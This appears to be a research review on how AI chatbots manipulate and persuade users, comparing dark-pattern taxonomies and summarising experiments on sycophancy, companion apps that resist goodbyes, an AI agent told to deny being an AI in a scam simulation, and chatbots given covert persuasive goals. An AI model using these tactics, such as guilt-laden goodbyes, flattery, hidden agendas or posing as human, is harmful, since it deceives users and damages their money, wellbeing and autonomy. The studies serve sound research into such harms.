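- **Sycophancy:** being even slightly dishonest to reinforce a user's views
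- **Anthropomorphisation:** suggesting that the chatbot is a person or something else it is not
- **Harmful generation:** producing harmful content
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a user's text while rephrasing or summarising it

Harmful generation fits poorly with the other five patterns. In one test, the user asks for an essay that promotes starvation diets. A model that complies may do serious harm without manipulating the user. A model's average score across all six patterns therefore mixes manipulation with willingness to help with harmful tasks.

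### The same technique under different names

The table compares seven techniques across seven lists. "Partly" means an entry covers only some cases, and a dash means the list has no clear equivalent.

| Technique | News labels (2019) | Cialdini | Brignull | PUPPET | CogManip | Siren Song | DarkBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | – | Liking | – | Flattery or liking | Ingratiating feedback | Excessive flattery | User retention (partly) |
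| False urgency | – | Scarcity | Fake urgency; fake scarcity | Scarcity | False urgency | – | – |
| Fear | Appeal to fear or prejudice | – | – | Fear or threat | Emotional blackmail | – | – |
| False authority | Appeal to authority | Authority | – | Authority; prestige transfer | Faking authority | Simulated authority | Anthropomorphisation (partly) |
| Selective evidence | – (card stacking left out) | – | Comparison prevention; hidden costs (both partly) | – | Strategic sandbagging (partly) | Brand favouritism; ideological steering (both partly) | Brand bias (partly) |
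| Social proof | Bandwagon | Social proof | Fake social proof | Bandwagon; peer or status threat | – | – | Sycophancy (partly) |
| Inducing self-doubt | – | – | – | Gaslighting; shame spirals | Denying facts; perspectival subversion | – | – |

No technique appears in all seven lists. Authority comes closest, although only some lists restrict the entry to fake authority. None of the lists has a separate entry for selective evidence, even though it is one of the easiest ways for a shopping assistant to mislead a customer without saying anything false.

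Self-doubt appears only in lists made for chatbots, probably because people writing for a newspaper or a web page don't know what each reader remembers. The news labels do include "doubt", but that means questioning the credibility of someone or something, such as a rival candidate. A tester who matched the lists by name alone would confuse criticism of a politician with attempts to make users doubt their own memory.

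"Sneaking" causes similar confusion. In interface design, it means hiding information, such as an extra charge. DarkBench uses the word for altering the meaning of a user's text, while Shi and colleagues consider undisclosed brand favouritism its closest equivalent. "Sandbagging" usually means performing badly on purpose, but CogManip uses it for a model that already favours one option, presents itself as neutral and filters out the alternatives.

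Some gaps in these lists reflect assumptions about what chatbots do. Kran and colleagues found that their own patterns fully covered four of Brignull's sixteen, partly covered three and left out nine. They excluded fake urgency and fake scarcity because language models rarely invent time limits or shortages, and confirmshaming because chatbots rarely use that kind of emotional pressure. These exclusions were reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot that sells nothing, but are much less so for a shopping assistant that earns a commission. Kran and colleagues themselves expect models built for other products to show other patterns.

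Because of these differences, developers cannot directly compare results from different lists. If the sleep assistant relied entirely on invented deadlines and frightening claims, it might show few problems on DarkBench, while PUPPET and CogManip have labels for both tactics.

### What borrowing leaves out

Propaganda labels apply to short passages. In the 2019 news articles, the average labelled passage was 47 characters long, less than half a sentence. Repetition is a partial exception, since annotators marked both the original phrase and its later copies. But an article is the same for every reader and doesn't change in response to what a reader says. Annotators can't use these labels to record that a chatbot asked about a user's worries and used the answer to frighten them three days later.

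Foot-in-the-door illustrates the problem. In psychology, the term means winning agreement to a small request and later making a larger one, which works because people like to be consistent. The sleep assistant might ask a user to keep a sleep diary, then to try a free sample, and finally to subscribe. PUPPET's sample line compresses the sequence into one message, which describes the full programme as a big commitment and suggests a free trial instead. This makes it closer to the reverse technique, door-in-the-face, in which a large request makes a smaller one seem reasonable.

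Interface catalogues also lose some categories when researchers apply them to text. Kran and colleagues left out hidden subscriptions and pre-selected options because these belong to the surrounding app, not to the model's replies. But when an assistant says "I'll set that up for you" and starts a monthly plan, both the reply and the app are involved. As chatbots make more purchases themselves, a list that covers only the conversation or only the screen will miss more of these cases.

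Lists borrowed from Cialdini or from research on biases don't distinguish influence from wrongdoing, because a label such as "authority" covers appeals to both real and invented specialists. Shen and colleagues illustrate the authority tactic with a claim that leading Harvard researchers have found an approach to be the most effective. If the researchers exist and did find this, the claim may be exactly what the user needs.

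### When a borrowed technique becomes manipulation

Many of these lists lack the test in the 2024 definition, which is whether a technique is likely to degrade the user's decision. Each of the main borrowed techniques meets that test under a different condition.

| Technique | Legitimate use by the sleep assistant | It becomes manipulation when... |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Praising a sleep diary that the user has kept carefully | the praise is unearned, or discourages the user from checking a claim |
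| Urgency | Mentioning that a real discount ends on Friday | the deadline is false, or leaves no time for a choice that needs thought |
| Fear | Warning that weeks of bad sleep can be a sign of illness | the danger is invented or exaggerated, or the fear hides a better option such as seeing a doctor |
| Authority | Citing a real sleep specialist and the evidence behind their view | the expert is fake, unqualified or secretly paid, or the name takes the place of evidence |
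| Selective evidence | Leaving out a study of a different supplement | the missing evidence would probably change the user's decision |
| Social proof | Reporting that most customers with the same problem reordered | the claim is false, or popularity reveals little about whether the product works |
| Self-doubt | Pointing out that the user has misread the dose on the label | the user was right, or the assistant uses one mistake to undermine their confidence in general |
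| Framing and defaults | Giving the success rate and the failure rate together | the presentation hides a relevant fact or commits the user to something they have not noticed |
| Small commitments | Suggesting a free sample, with the later price stated | the assistant conceals the larger request, or uses the earlier agreement to make refusal feel inconsistent |

After labelling a technique, a tester still has to look outside the transcript to check most of these conditions. For example, they need the shop's prices to tell whether a deadline is real, and the studies the assistant didn't mention to tell whether an omission matters. CogManip partly avoids this problem by looking for signs of bad faith in the model's reasoning, but a model can also repeat a false deadline because the shop supplied it and nothing indicated that it was false.

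An accurate warning can still be manipulative. Suppose the shop really does raise its price ten minutes after each conversation begins, but only to hurry people. Brignull's label of "fake urgency" fits this case badly because the deadline is real. Under the 2024 definition, it is still manipulation if ten minutes is too short for a sensible decision about a health product and the pressure is likely to make customers skip checks they would otherwise make. The same deadline might be harmless for someone reordering a supplement they have used for years.

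## How does each mechanism lead to economic, psychological, political or autonomy harm?

How a false deadline influences a customer is a separate question from how it harms them. El-Sayed and colleagues list eight types of harm that can result from AI persuasion.

| Harm | What it covers | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Losing access to money or resources, or the ability to take part in financial decisions | Personalised scams cost many people their pensions |
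| Physical | Injury, illness or death | A user follows a model's incorrect treatment plan instead of getting effective care |
| Environmental | Damage to living things, pollution and climate change | An AI persuades farmers to use an unsafe pesticide |
| Psychological | Damage to mental and emotional well-being | A chatbot keeps agreeing that nobody understands the user, who then doesn't seek professional help |
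| Sociocultural | Damage to social cohesion and to how well groups live together | Long use of an AI companion leads to radicalisation and isolation |
| Political | Damage to people's political decisions, or to public debate and institutions | A voting-advice chatbot persuades a user to back a candidate who opposes one of the user's core values |
| Privacy | Violation of a legal or moral right to privacy | An AI persuades a user to reveal passwords |
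| Autonomy | Weakening a person's ability to make their own choices, informed by reason and facts | A user relies more and more on an AI for important life choices |

The types of harm overlap. In another example, a mental health chatbot advises an anxious user to avoid public places, and the user eventually quits their job. El-Sayed and colleagues list this as economic harm, although it could also be psychological.

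### Two lists with few links between them

El-Sayed and colleagues do not work out which mechanisms lead to which harms. They put the harms in one appendix and the mechanisms in another, and connect them only through scattered examples. For instance, a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a lonely user connects sycophancy to psychological harm, and an autocrat's chatbot that answers questions with misleading statistics connects selective evidence to political harm. In many other examples, they write only that an AI "persuades" or "manipulates" someone. In one of these, an AI recommends a pesticide to farmers, but it might have lied, frightened them or made an honest mistake.

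The argument that manipulation makes bad outcomes more likely applies to every manipulative technique, so it gives no reason to expect guilt, for example, to cause financial harm rather than political harm. To connect a particular mechanism to a particular harm, researchers need to show what the system does, how that affects the person, what the person then believes or does, and what harm follows.

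### Economic harm: trust and investment scams

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend someone online and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking, and five people whom scammers had targeted. The scams have three stages:

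1. Scammers message large numbers of strangers and look for those who have money and seem lonely or trusting.
2. Over weeks or months, they send friendly daily messages, copy the person's interests and invent a life story.
3. Senior scammers direct the person to a fake trading platform, show them false profits, and press them to invest more. When the person tries to withdraw their money, the scammers invent fees or freeze the account.

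In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist mostly of text messages. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could handle the second stage alone by asking 22 volunteers to text two strangers on WhatsApp for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent made small typing errors, waited before replying and kept summaries of earlier conversations. The researchers had instructed it to deny being an AI. Both strangers followed plans adapted from scammers' playbooks, and on the seventh day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

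The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. One said it "made me feel heard and understood".

With only 22 volunteers, these percentages amount to about ten installations against four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, which may explain some of the difference. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, although *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026), which reports the same figures, describes them as scammers.

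The study also leaves two gaps in the causal chain. Both partners spent the week building trust, so the study does not show how many volunteers would have installed an app without that trust. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing savings. In real scams, trust can lead to ruinous losses, but insiders said that experienced people still handle the final stage because it is too important to automate. An AI could therefore do most of the work of a scam without ever mentioning money.

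### Psychological harm: companions that resist goodbyes

Companion apps usually earn more when people use them for longer, which gives their developers a reason to delay users who are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o posed as a user, chatted briefly and said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

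The researchers then asked 1,161 adults to chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Jessie replied in one of six ways, and people could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Sample wording | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
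|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
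| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

*The rating experiment used a more neutral ordinary goodbye: "Okay. That's all for now."*

All five manipulative replies kept people talking for longer. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of them, often to object. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the promise to say "one more thing". Guilt did not explain the effect of any reply, even "I need you!", and neither did enjoyment. A tester who labelled "I need you!" as an appeal to guilt would have described the message accurately but might have misjudged its effect on the user.

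Guilt might matter more in a long relationship. De Freitas and colleagues found no difference in the effect of the "one more thing" reply between five-minute and 15-minute conversations, but they did not test guilt in that experiment, and 15 minutes is too short to form much of a bond.

The experiments show that these messages can briefly annoy people and hold their attention. They did not measure loneliness, distress or use of the app over the following weeks, so they don't establish the lasting psychological harm that critics of companion apps fear. The results are arguably more relevant to autonomy. In a sample of conversations where people replied to a manipulative goodbye, 75% said again that they wanted to leave. But the researchers had told everyone when to say goodbye, so the original decision to leave was not really their own.

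The fear-of-missing-out reply kept people longest, but people who received it were no more likely to want to quit the app than those who received an ordinary goodbye. A company that relied on complaints or cancellations to find harmful messages would probably miss this reply.

### Political harm: accurate facts and a misleading choice

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot which of two candidates is closer to their views. The voter cares equally about ten issues and agrees with Adams on seven of them and with Brown on four. The chatbot discusses only the four issues on which the voter agrees with Brown. Adams shares the voter's view on one of these, so Brown appears to be the closer match by four issues to one.

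A chatbot that says only true things may still lead a voter to choose the candidate who is further from their own views, because the evidence it selects gives the voter a mistaken impression of the candidates. Framing could work in a similar way. A chatbot might accurately describe a housing policy by the number of tenants it protects or by the number it leaves out.

There is some evidence for each of the first two steps. The pro-Russian campaign that Icard and colleagues studied used AI to write one-sided articles, so selective political content is already in circulation. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, people chose between public health programmes, and the results show that framing can reverse policy preferences. But that experiment did not involve AI, and Icard and colleagues did not measure whether the articles changed anyone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues found that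 AI can shift views on British policy, but they did not isolate the effects of selective evidence or framing.

None of these studies tests whether voters end up choosing a candidate who doesn't match their priorities. A better test would record voters' priorities in advance, give some voters a balanced comparison of the candidates and others a selective one, and then check which group's choices match their priorities more closely. This test would still not measure damage to public debate as a whole, which El-Sayed and colleagues also count as political harm.

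### Autonomy harm: agreement and reliance

The best-supported of the four chains begins when a chatbot takes the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

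The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. The table gives the difference endorsement made, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
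|---|---|---|
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |

People also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of these after a critical reply, but in only 50% after a sycophantic one. One possible reason is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

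Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed how much sycophancy affected these judgements. This is a good argument for classifying techniques separately, because making a sycophantic chatbot sound more mechanical would probably not solve this problem.

The comparison may make sycophancy look somewhat more powerful than it is. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the researchers told the critical chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

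In the imagined conflicts, forum users had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so greater confidence probably meant worse judgement. No one had independently judged the real conflicts, and some of the people in them may well have been right.

The evidence for growing reliance is weaker. People in the live experiment rated themselves 13% more likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again for similar questions, and they trusted it more. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to these results. A study would need to run for months to find out whether people return, ask the chatbot about more of their decisions and gradually lose the habit of thinking for themselves.

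### Which links have experimental support?

The table below applies the evidence from these studies to the six mechanisms. "Shown" would mean an experiment isolated the mechanism and measured the harm itself. "In part" means an experiment measured a step towards the harm, or tested several techniques together. "Conjectured" means the link rests on reasoning or real cases, without such an experiment.

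| Mechanism | Economic | Psychological | Political | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | In part: people installed an app after a week of friendly messages | In part: needy goodbyes made people angry | Conjectured | In part: sycophancy made people surer that they were right |
| Anthropomorphism | Conjectured | In part: the same goodbyes imitated human feelings | Conjectured | Conjectured; a warm style did not change people's judgements |
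| Personalisation | Conjectured | Conjectured | Conjectured | Conjectured |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Conjectured, though common in real scams | Conjectured | Conjectured | Conjectured |
| Manipulative strategies | Conjectured | In part: pressure to stay made people angry | Conjectured | In part: pressure kept people talking after a goodbye |
| Alteration of choice environment | In part: a persuasive chatbot sold more sponsored books | Conjectured | In part: framing changed a policy choice, without AI | Conjectured |

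No link qualifies as "shown", partly because of ethical limits on the experiments that could show one. The link between sycophancy and autonomy harm comes closest. Some entries are approximate. For example, the chatbot that sold books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment used a mixture of techniques, so the result cannot be attributed to one mechanism.

The evidence gap for deception is surprising, because El-Sayed and colleagues rank it among the most harmful mechanisms and lies are central to fraud. Gressel and colleagues' AI lied about being human, but they did not compare it with one that told the truth. A "conjectured" link may still be strong, so developers shouldn't treat the word as a sign of low risk.

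### Why the same mechanism can cause different harms

A single mechanism can lead to several kinds of harm in the same case. In a romance-baiting scam, a person who trusts the scammer may first reveal details about their job, family and finances, which harms their privacy. They may then lose their savings and suffer lasting distress when they discover the fraud. Cheng and colleagues' results are relevant to sociocultural harm as well as autonomy harm, because sycophancy could damage relationships if it makes people less willing to apologise.

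Several mechanisms can also contribute to one harm. The scammers combine a false identity with personal details, flattery and, near the end, urgent requests for money. Removing one of these might stop the scam, weaken it, or make little difference if the others can replace it. Adding up the harm from each mechanism would be misleading, because some may work only in combination.

The setting often determines which harm follows. False authority can lead someone to lose money when they ask about investments, or to harm their health when they ask about medicine. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore call for more research on how mechanisms interact with context, such as how much anthropomorphism matters in politics.

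### Does autonomy count twice?

El-Sayed and colleagues treat autonomy both as part of process harm and as one of the eight types of harm in their appendix, which can look like counting the same harm twice.

The process harm concerns a particular decision, such as a purchase someone makes because of a false deadline, while the examples in the appendix concern a person's long-term ability to make decisions. Someone who depends on an AI for important choices may lose touch with their own circumstances, become worse at making decisions, or stop wanting to make them.

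Manipulation and the loss of independent judgment can occur separately. A customer may fall for one false deadline and remain just as capable of making later decisions. An honest AI may give such good advice that a user stops thinking for themselves, even though it never manipulated them.

But El-Sayed and colleagues define autonomy harm more broadly than their examples require. Their definition includes the potential to undermine someone's ability to make informed choices, which would also cover the false deadline. Suppose an assistant misleads 100 customers with such a deadline, and five of them later stop comparing products for themselves. A tester using the broad definition might record 100 process harms and 100 autonomy harms for the same decisions. If autonomy harm covered only lasting effects, the tester would record 100 process harms and five autonomy harms.

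The broad definition also weakens the researchers' claim that manipulation makes harmful outcomes more likely. If damage to the immediate decision counts as an outcome, the claim is true by definition for autonomy harm, though experiments can still test it for financial loss, harm to health or lasting dependence.

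## Do manipulative techniques change minds more than facts do?

Researchers have rarely compared a manipulative message with an honest one that argues for the same thing, so for most links between mechanisms and harms, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues came closer than most to this comparison by giving one chatbot two different sets of instructions and testing both on the public.

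### Nine studies in three countries

Each of the 10,101 British, American and Indian participants considered one decision about public policy, money or health. They first recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over cards with short written arguments, while the rest chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Both the cards and the chatbot favoured one option.

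The researchers always gave the chatbot the covert goal of winning the participant over to that option. In one condition, they also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. In the other, they told it to use particular manipulative cues. Afterwards, participants recorded their view again and had two chances to act on it.

| Domain | Decision | Action without money | Action with money |
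|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a national policy, such as reforming farm subsidies in India | Sign a petition | Donate some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Divide an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest an extra £1 that might double or halve |
| Health | Choose between two supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a short trial |

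*Amounts are for the United Kingdom.*

The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, and the researchers explained this at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways. If people began neutral or on the promoted side, their belief counted as strengthened when it moved at least halfway to the promoted end of the scale, for example from 40 to 15. If they began on the other side, their belief counted as flipped when it crossed the midpoint.

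The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people it happened to divided by the number it did not happen to. In the finance studies, 327 people switched to the fund the manipulative chatbot favoured and 175 did not, so the odds were 327 ÷ 175, or 1.869. Among people who read cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.543. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot and the cards worked equally well.

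The share of people who switched rose from 35% to 65%. That is an odds ratio of 3.44, but people were less than twice as likely to switch. The table below therefore converts the researchers' counts into percentages.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
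| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
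| Health: gave up bonus for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two chatbots.*

### What the instruction to manipulate added

In finance and public policy, the chatbot changed minds more often than the cards did, and most of this difference appeared even when the chatbot had no instruction to manipulate. For example, the share of people who switched funds was 27 percentage points higher with the chatbot that had only a covert goal than with the cards. Telling the chatbot to manipulate added only three points.

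The two chatbots differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes, two of them in health. Manipulation may still have had an effect on the other nine, because a real gain of two or three points could be too small for the studies to confirm. The chatbot instructed to manipulate did at least as well as the other on all twelve outcomes, though these are not independent tests because the same people contributed to several of them.

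An LLM judge counted manipulative cues in the public policy conversations, the only domain in which the researchers had validated it. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the chatbot with only a covert goal. Yet people changed their minds, signed petitions and donated at similar rates with both chatbots.

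When 8.8% of responses contain a cue, many more than 8.8% of users can see one. Suppose a conversation has five responses, each with the same independent chance of containing a cue. Then 37% of people would see at least one cue from the covert-goal chatbot, compared with 84% from the other chatbot. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. Even so, the studies compare a lot of manipulation with a little, rather than with none, which makes a difference harder to detect.

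The secret goal also complicates the comparison, because a chatbot that hides which side it is on lacks transparency even if everything it says is true. No participant talked to a chatbot that argued honestly and openly for one option. The studies can therefore show how much the instruction to use certain cues adds to the persuasive effect of a chatbot with a hidden goal, but not how much manipulation adds to rational persuasion.

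### Differences between domains and countries

The chatbots had their largest effects in finance and their smallest in health. Part of the reason may be that the health cards themselves used a persuasive technique, testimonials. They contained what looked like reviews from a focus group, including one from a user of a sleep supplement who was "out cold in 15 minutes". The health cards strengthened the preferences of 58% of the people who already leaned that way or were neutral, while the finance cards, which gave analysts' opinions, did so for only 17%. A chatbot therefore had much less room to improve on the health cards.

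Participants also rated the health chatbot poorly when it had only a covert goal, giving it 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 4.3 for the public policy chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in safety rules on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. When the researchers told it to manipulate, participants rated it as more knowledgeable and more helpful. The instruction may therefore have worked in health partly because it made the chatbot more forthcoming. Nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so their contribution is unknown.

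Results from India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed from each other in five of 12. In public policy and health, for instance, participants in India were more willing to take action or give up money, although fewer strengthened their beliefs.

These comparisons combine people who chatted with people who read cards, so they do not show that AI manipulates people in one country more easily than in another. Participants in India may have been more willing to donate or to see an adviser, whatever they had read. The policies, funds and bonuses also varied between countries. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a test in the UK predicts what will happen in India.

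### Which cues went with changed minds?

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were more likely to change their beliefs if they encountered othering or attempts to cast doubt on their environment (such as the news media), and less likely if they encountered appeals to fear or guilt.

These results don't show that guilt backfires, because the model chose when to use each cue and the cues were not assigned at random. It may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the cue and the failure to persuade, just as sicker patients tend to receive more medicine and also to die more often. The positive results could have a similar explanation, since a model may be more likely to criticise an out-group when the user has already shown some dislike of it.

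Chance is another possible explanation, because the researchers tested 32 pairs of cues and outcomes (eight cues and four outcomes) without correcting for the number of tests. Even if no cue had any effect, one or two pairs would probably pass the usual 5% threshold. The analysis also covers only public policy, and people may react to guilt differently in a conversation about their health.

A better experiment would give everyone the same argument and add an appeal to guilt for a randomly chosen half. De Freitas and colleagues did something similar with companion chatbots' replies to users saying goodbye, but they measured whether people kept talking, not what they believed.

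### Hidden goals in everyday advice

Shen and colleagues tested whether software designed to detect manipulation can predict how much people change their minds. Their 1,035 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. The chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none, and was either given a profile of the user or not. Before and after the chat, participants rated a statement related to the incentive, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the investment is risky.

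The researchers then scored the conversations using four existing automated methods for judging manipulation or persuasion. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. When the researchers instead asked language models to predict the change directly, the predictions correlated moderately with the actual change, at about 0.3 to 0.5, although some models' predictions were consistently too high or too low.

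This is weaker evidence against the power of manipulative tactics than it appears. The comparison measured how much each person's belief changed but not in which direction, so someone who moved away from the chatbot's position counted the same as someone who moved toward it. A method that often mislabels tactics would also fail to predict belief change, even if the tactics worked well.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, by Sabour and colleagues, tested hidden goals more directly. Its 233 participants made financial and emotional decisions with AI help. According to Shen and colleagues, systems with hidden manipulative goals moved people towards harmful options, and the hidden goal alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between the two. But the result resembles what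 Akbulut and colleagues found in finance and public policy, where a chatbot given only a side to argue persuaded people almost as well as one told which tactics to use.

### The persuasive power of many claims

The best-supported explanation for how chatbots persuade people without manipulative cues is that they give them a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies chosen at random, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. One group of chatbots was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

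On a 100-point scale, the basic instruction moved people's opinions by 8.3 points and the instruction to provide information moved them by 10.6. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, a political campaigning technique that relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience.

The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. If that relationship were causal and constant, ten more claims would move opinions by about three more points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models that had received their developers' own training.

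Personalisation made little difference in short political conversations, adding less than half a point on average, and it did not greatly strengthen the effect of other techniques. It may matter more elsewhere.

The eight strategies came from research on political persuasion, not from a list of manipulative tactics, so the experiments did not compare information with gaslighting or false deadlines. They do show that psychological techniques are not automatically more persuasive than giving people facts.

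Other studies have had similar results. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the experiments showed that AI persuaded these voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues found the pattern again in their contest between AI systems and human persuaders. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when limits on length and speed removed its advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how much they changed opinions. The number of claims also predicted opinion change better than the number of words did, so length alone does not seem to explain the effect.

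### When some of the claims are false

A claim that someone can check can still be false. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make about 22 claims in a conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made fewer than six, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive chatbot would therefore make between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot.

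These false claims do not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they simply told it to provide information. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also compared all their conditions and found that, after accounting for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive. The falsehoods may be a by-product of asking for more and more evidence, since a model can keep making claims after it runs out of good facts.

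False claims do not seem to be less persuasive than accurate ones. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had similar associations with opinion change. People who heard a higher share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

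Persuasion by volume can be largely truthful, depending on the model. The 2026 contest used newer models, and some were far less accurate than the human persuaders, but others were more accurate on average.

Even a stream of true claims might be manipulative under the 2024 definition, depending on why more claims are more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may judge how strong a case is by the number of arguments. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion, but the third could be manipulative because it relies on a mental shortcut.

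In follow-up results, the AI's effect did not fade faster than that of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so the AI's effect should have faded faster if it had simply overwhelmed people. The results are therefore a little evidence for the first two explanations. They also show that one conversation rarely changes an opinion permanently.

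### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Information is less effective when the goal is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address.

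In the researchers' second experiment, conversations with the chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies they compared, information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it.

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model choosing among them | 23.7 points |
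| Helping people plan when and how they will act | 21.2 points |
| Building from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 points |

*The other four strategies fell between the first and last rows.*

These four included stirring up emotion and making people think about regretting not acting. Some of the eight could easily become manipulative, though helping someone plan a task they already want to do is usually harmless. The weakest strategy had most of the effect of the strongest, so the choice of technique mattered less than whether the conversation took place.

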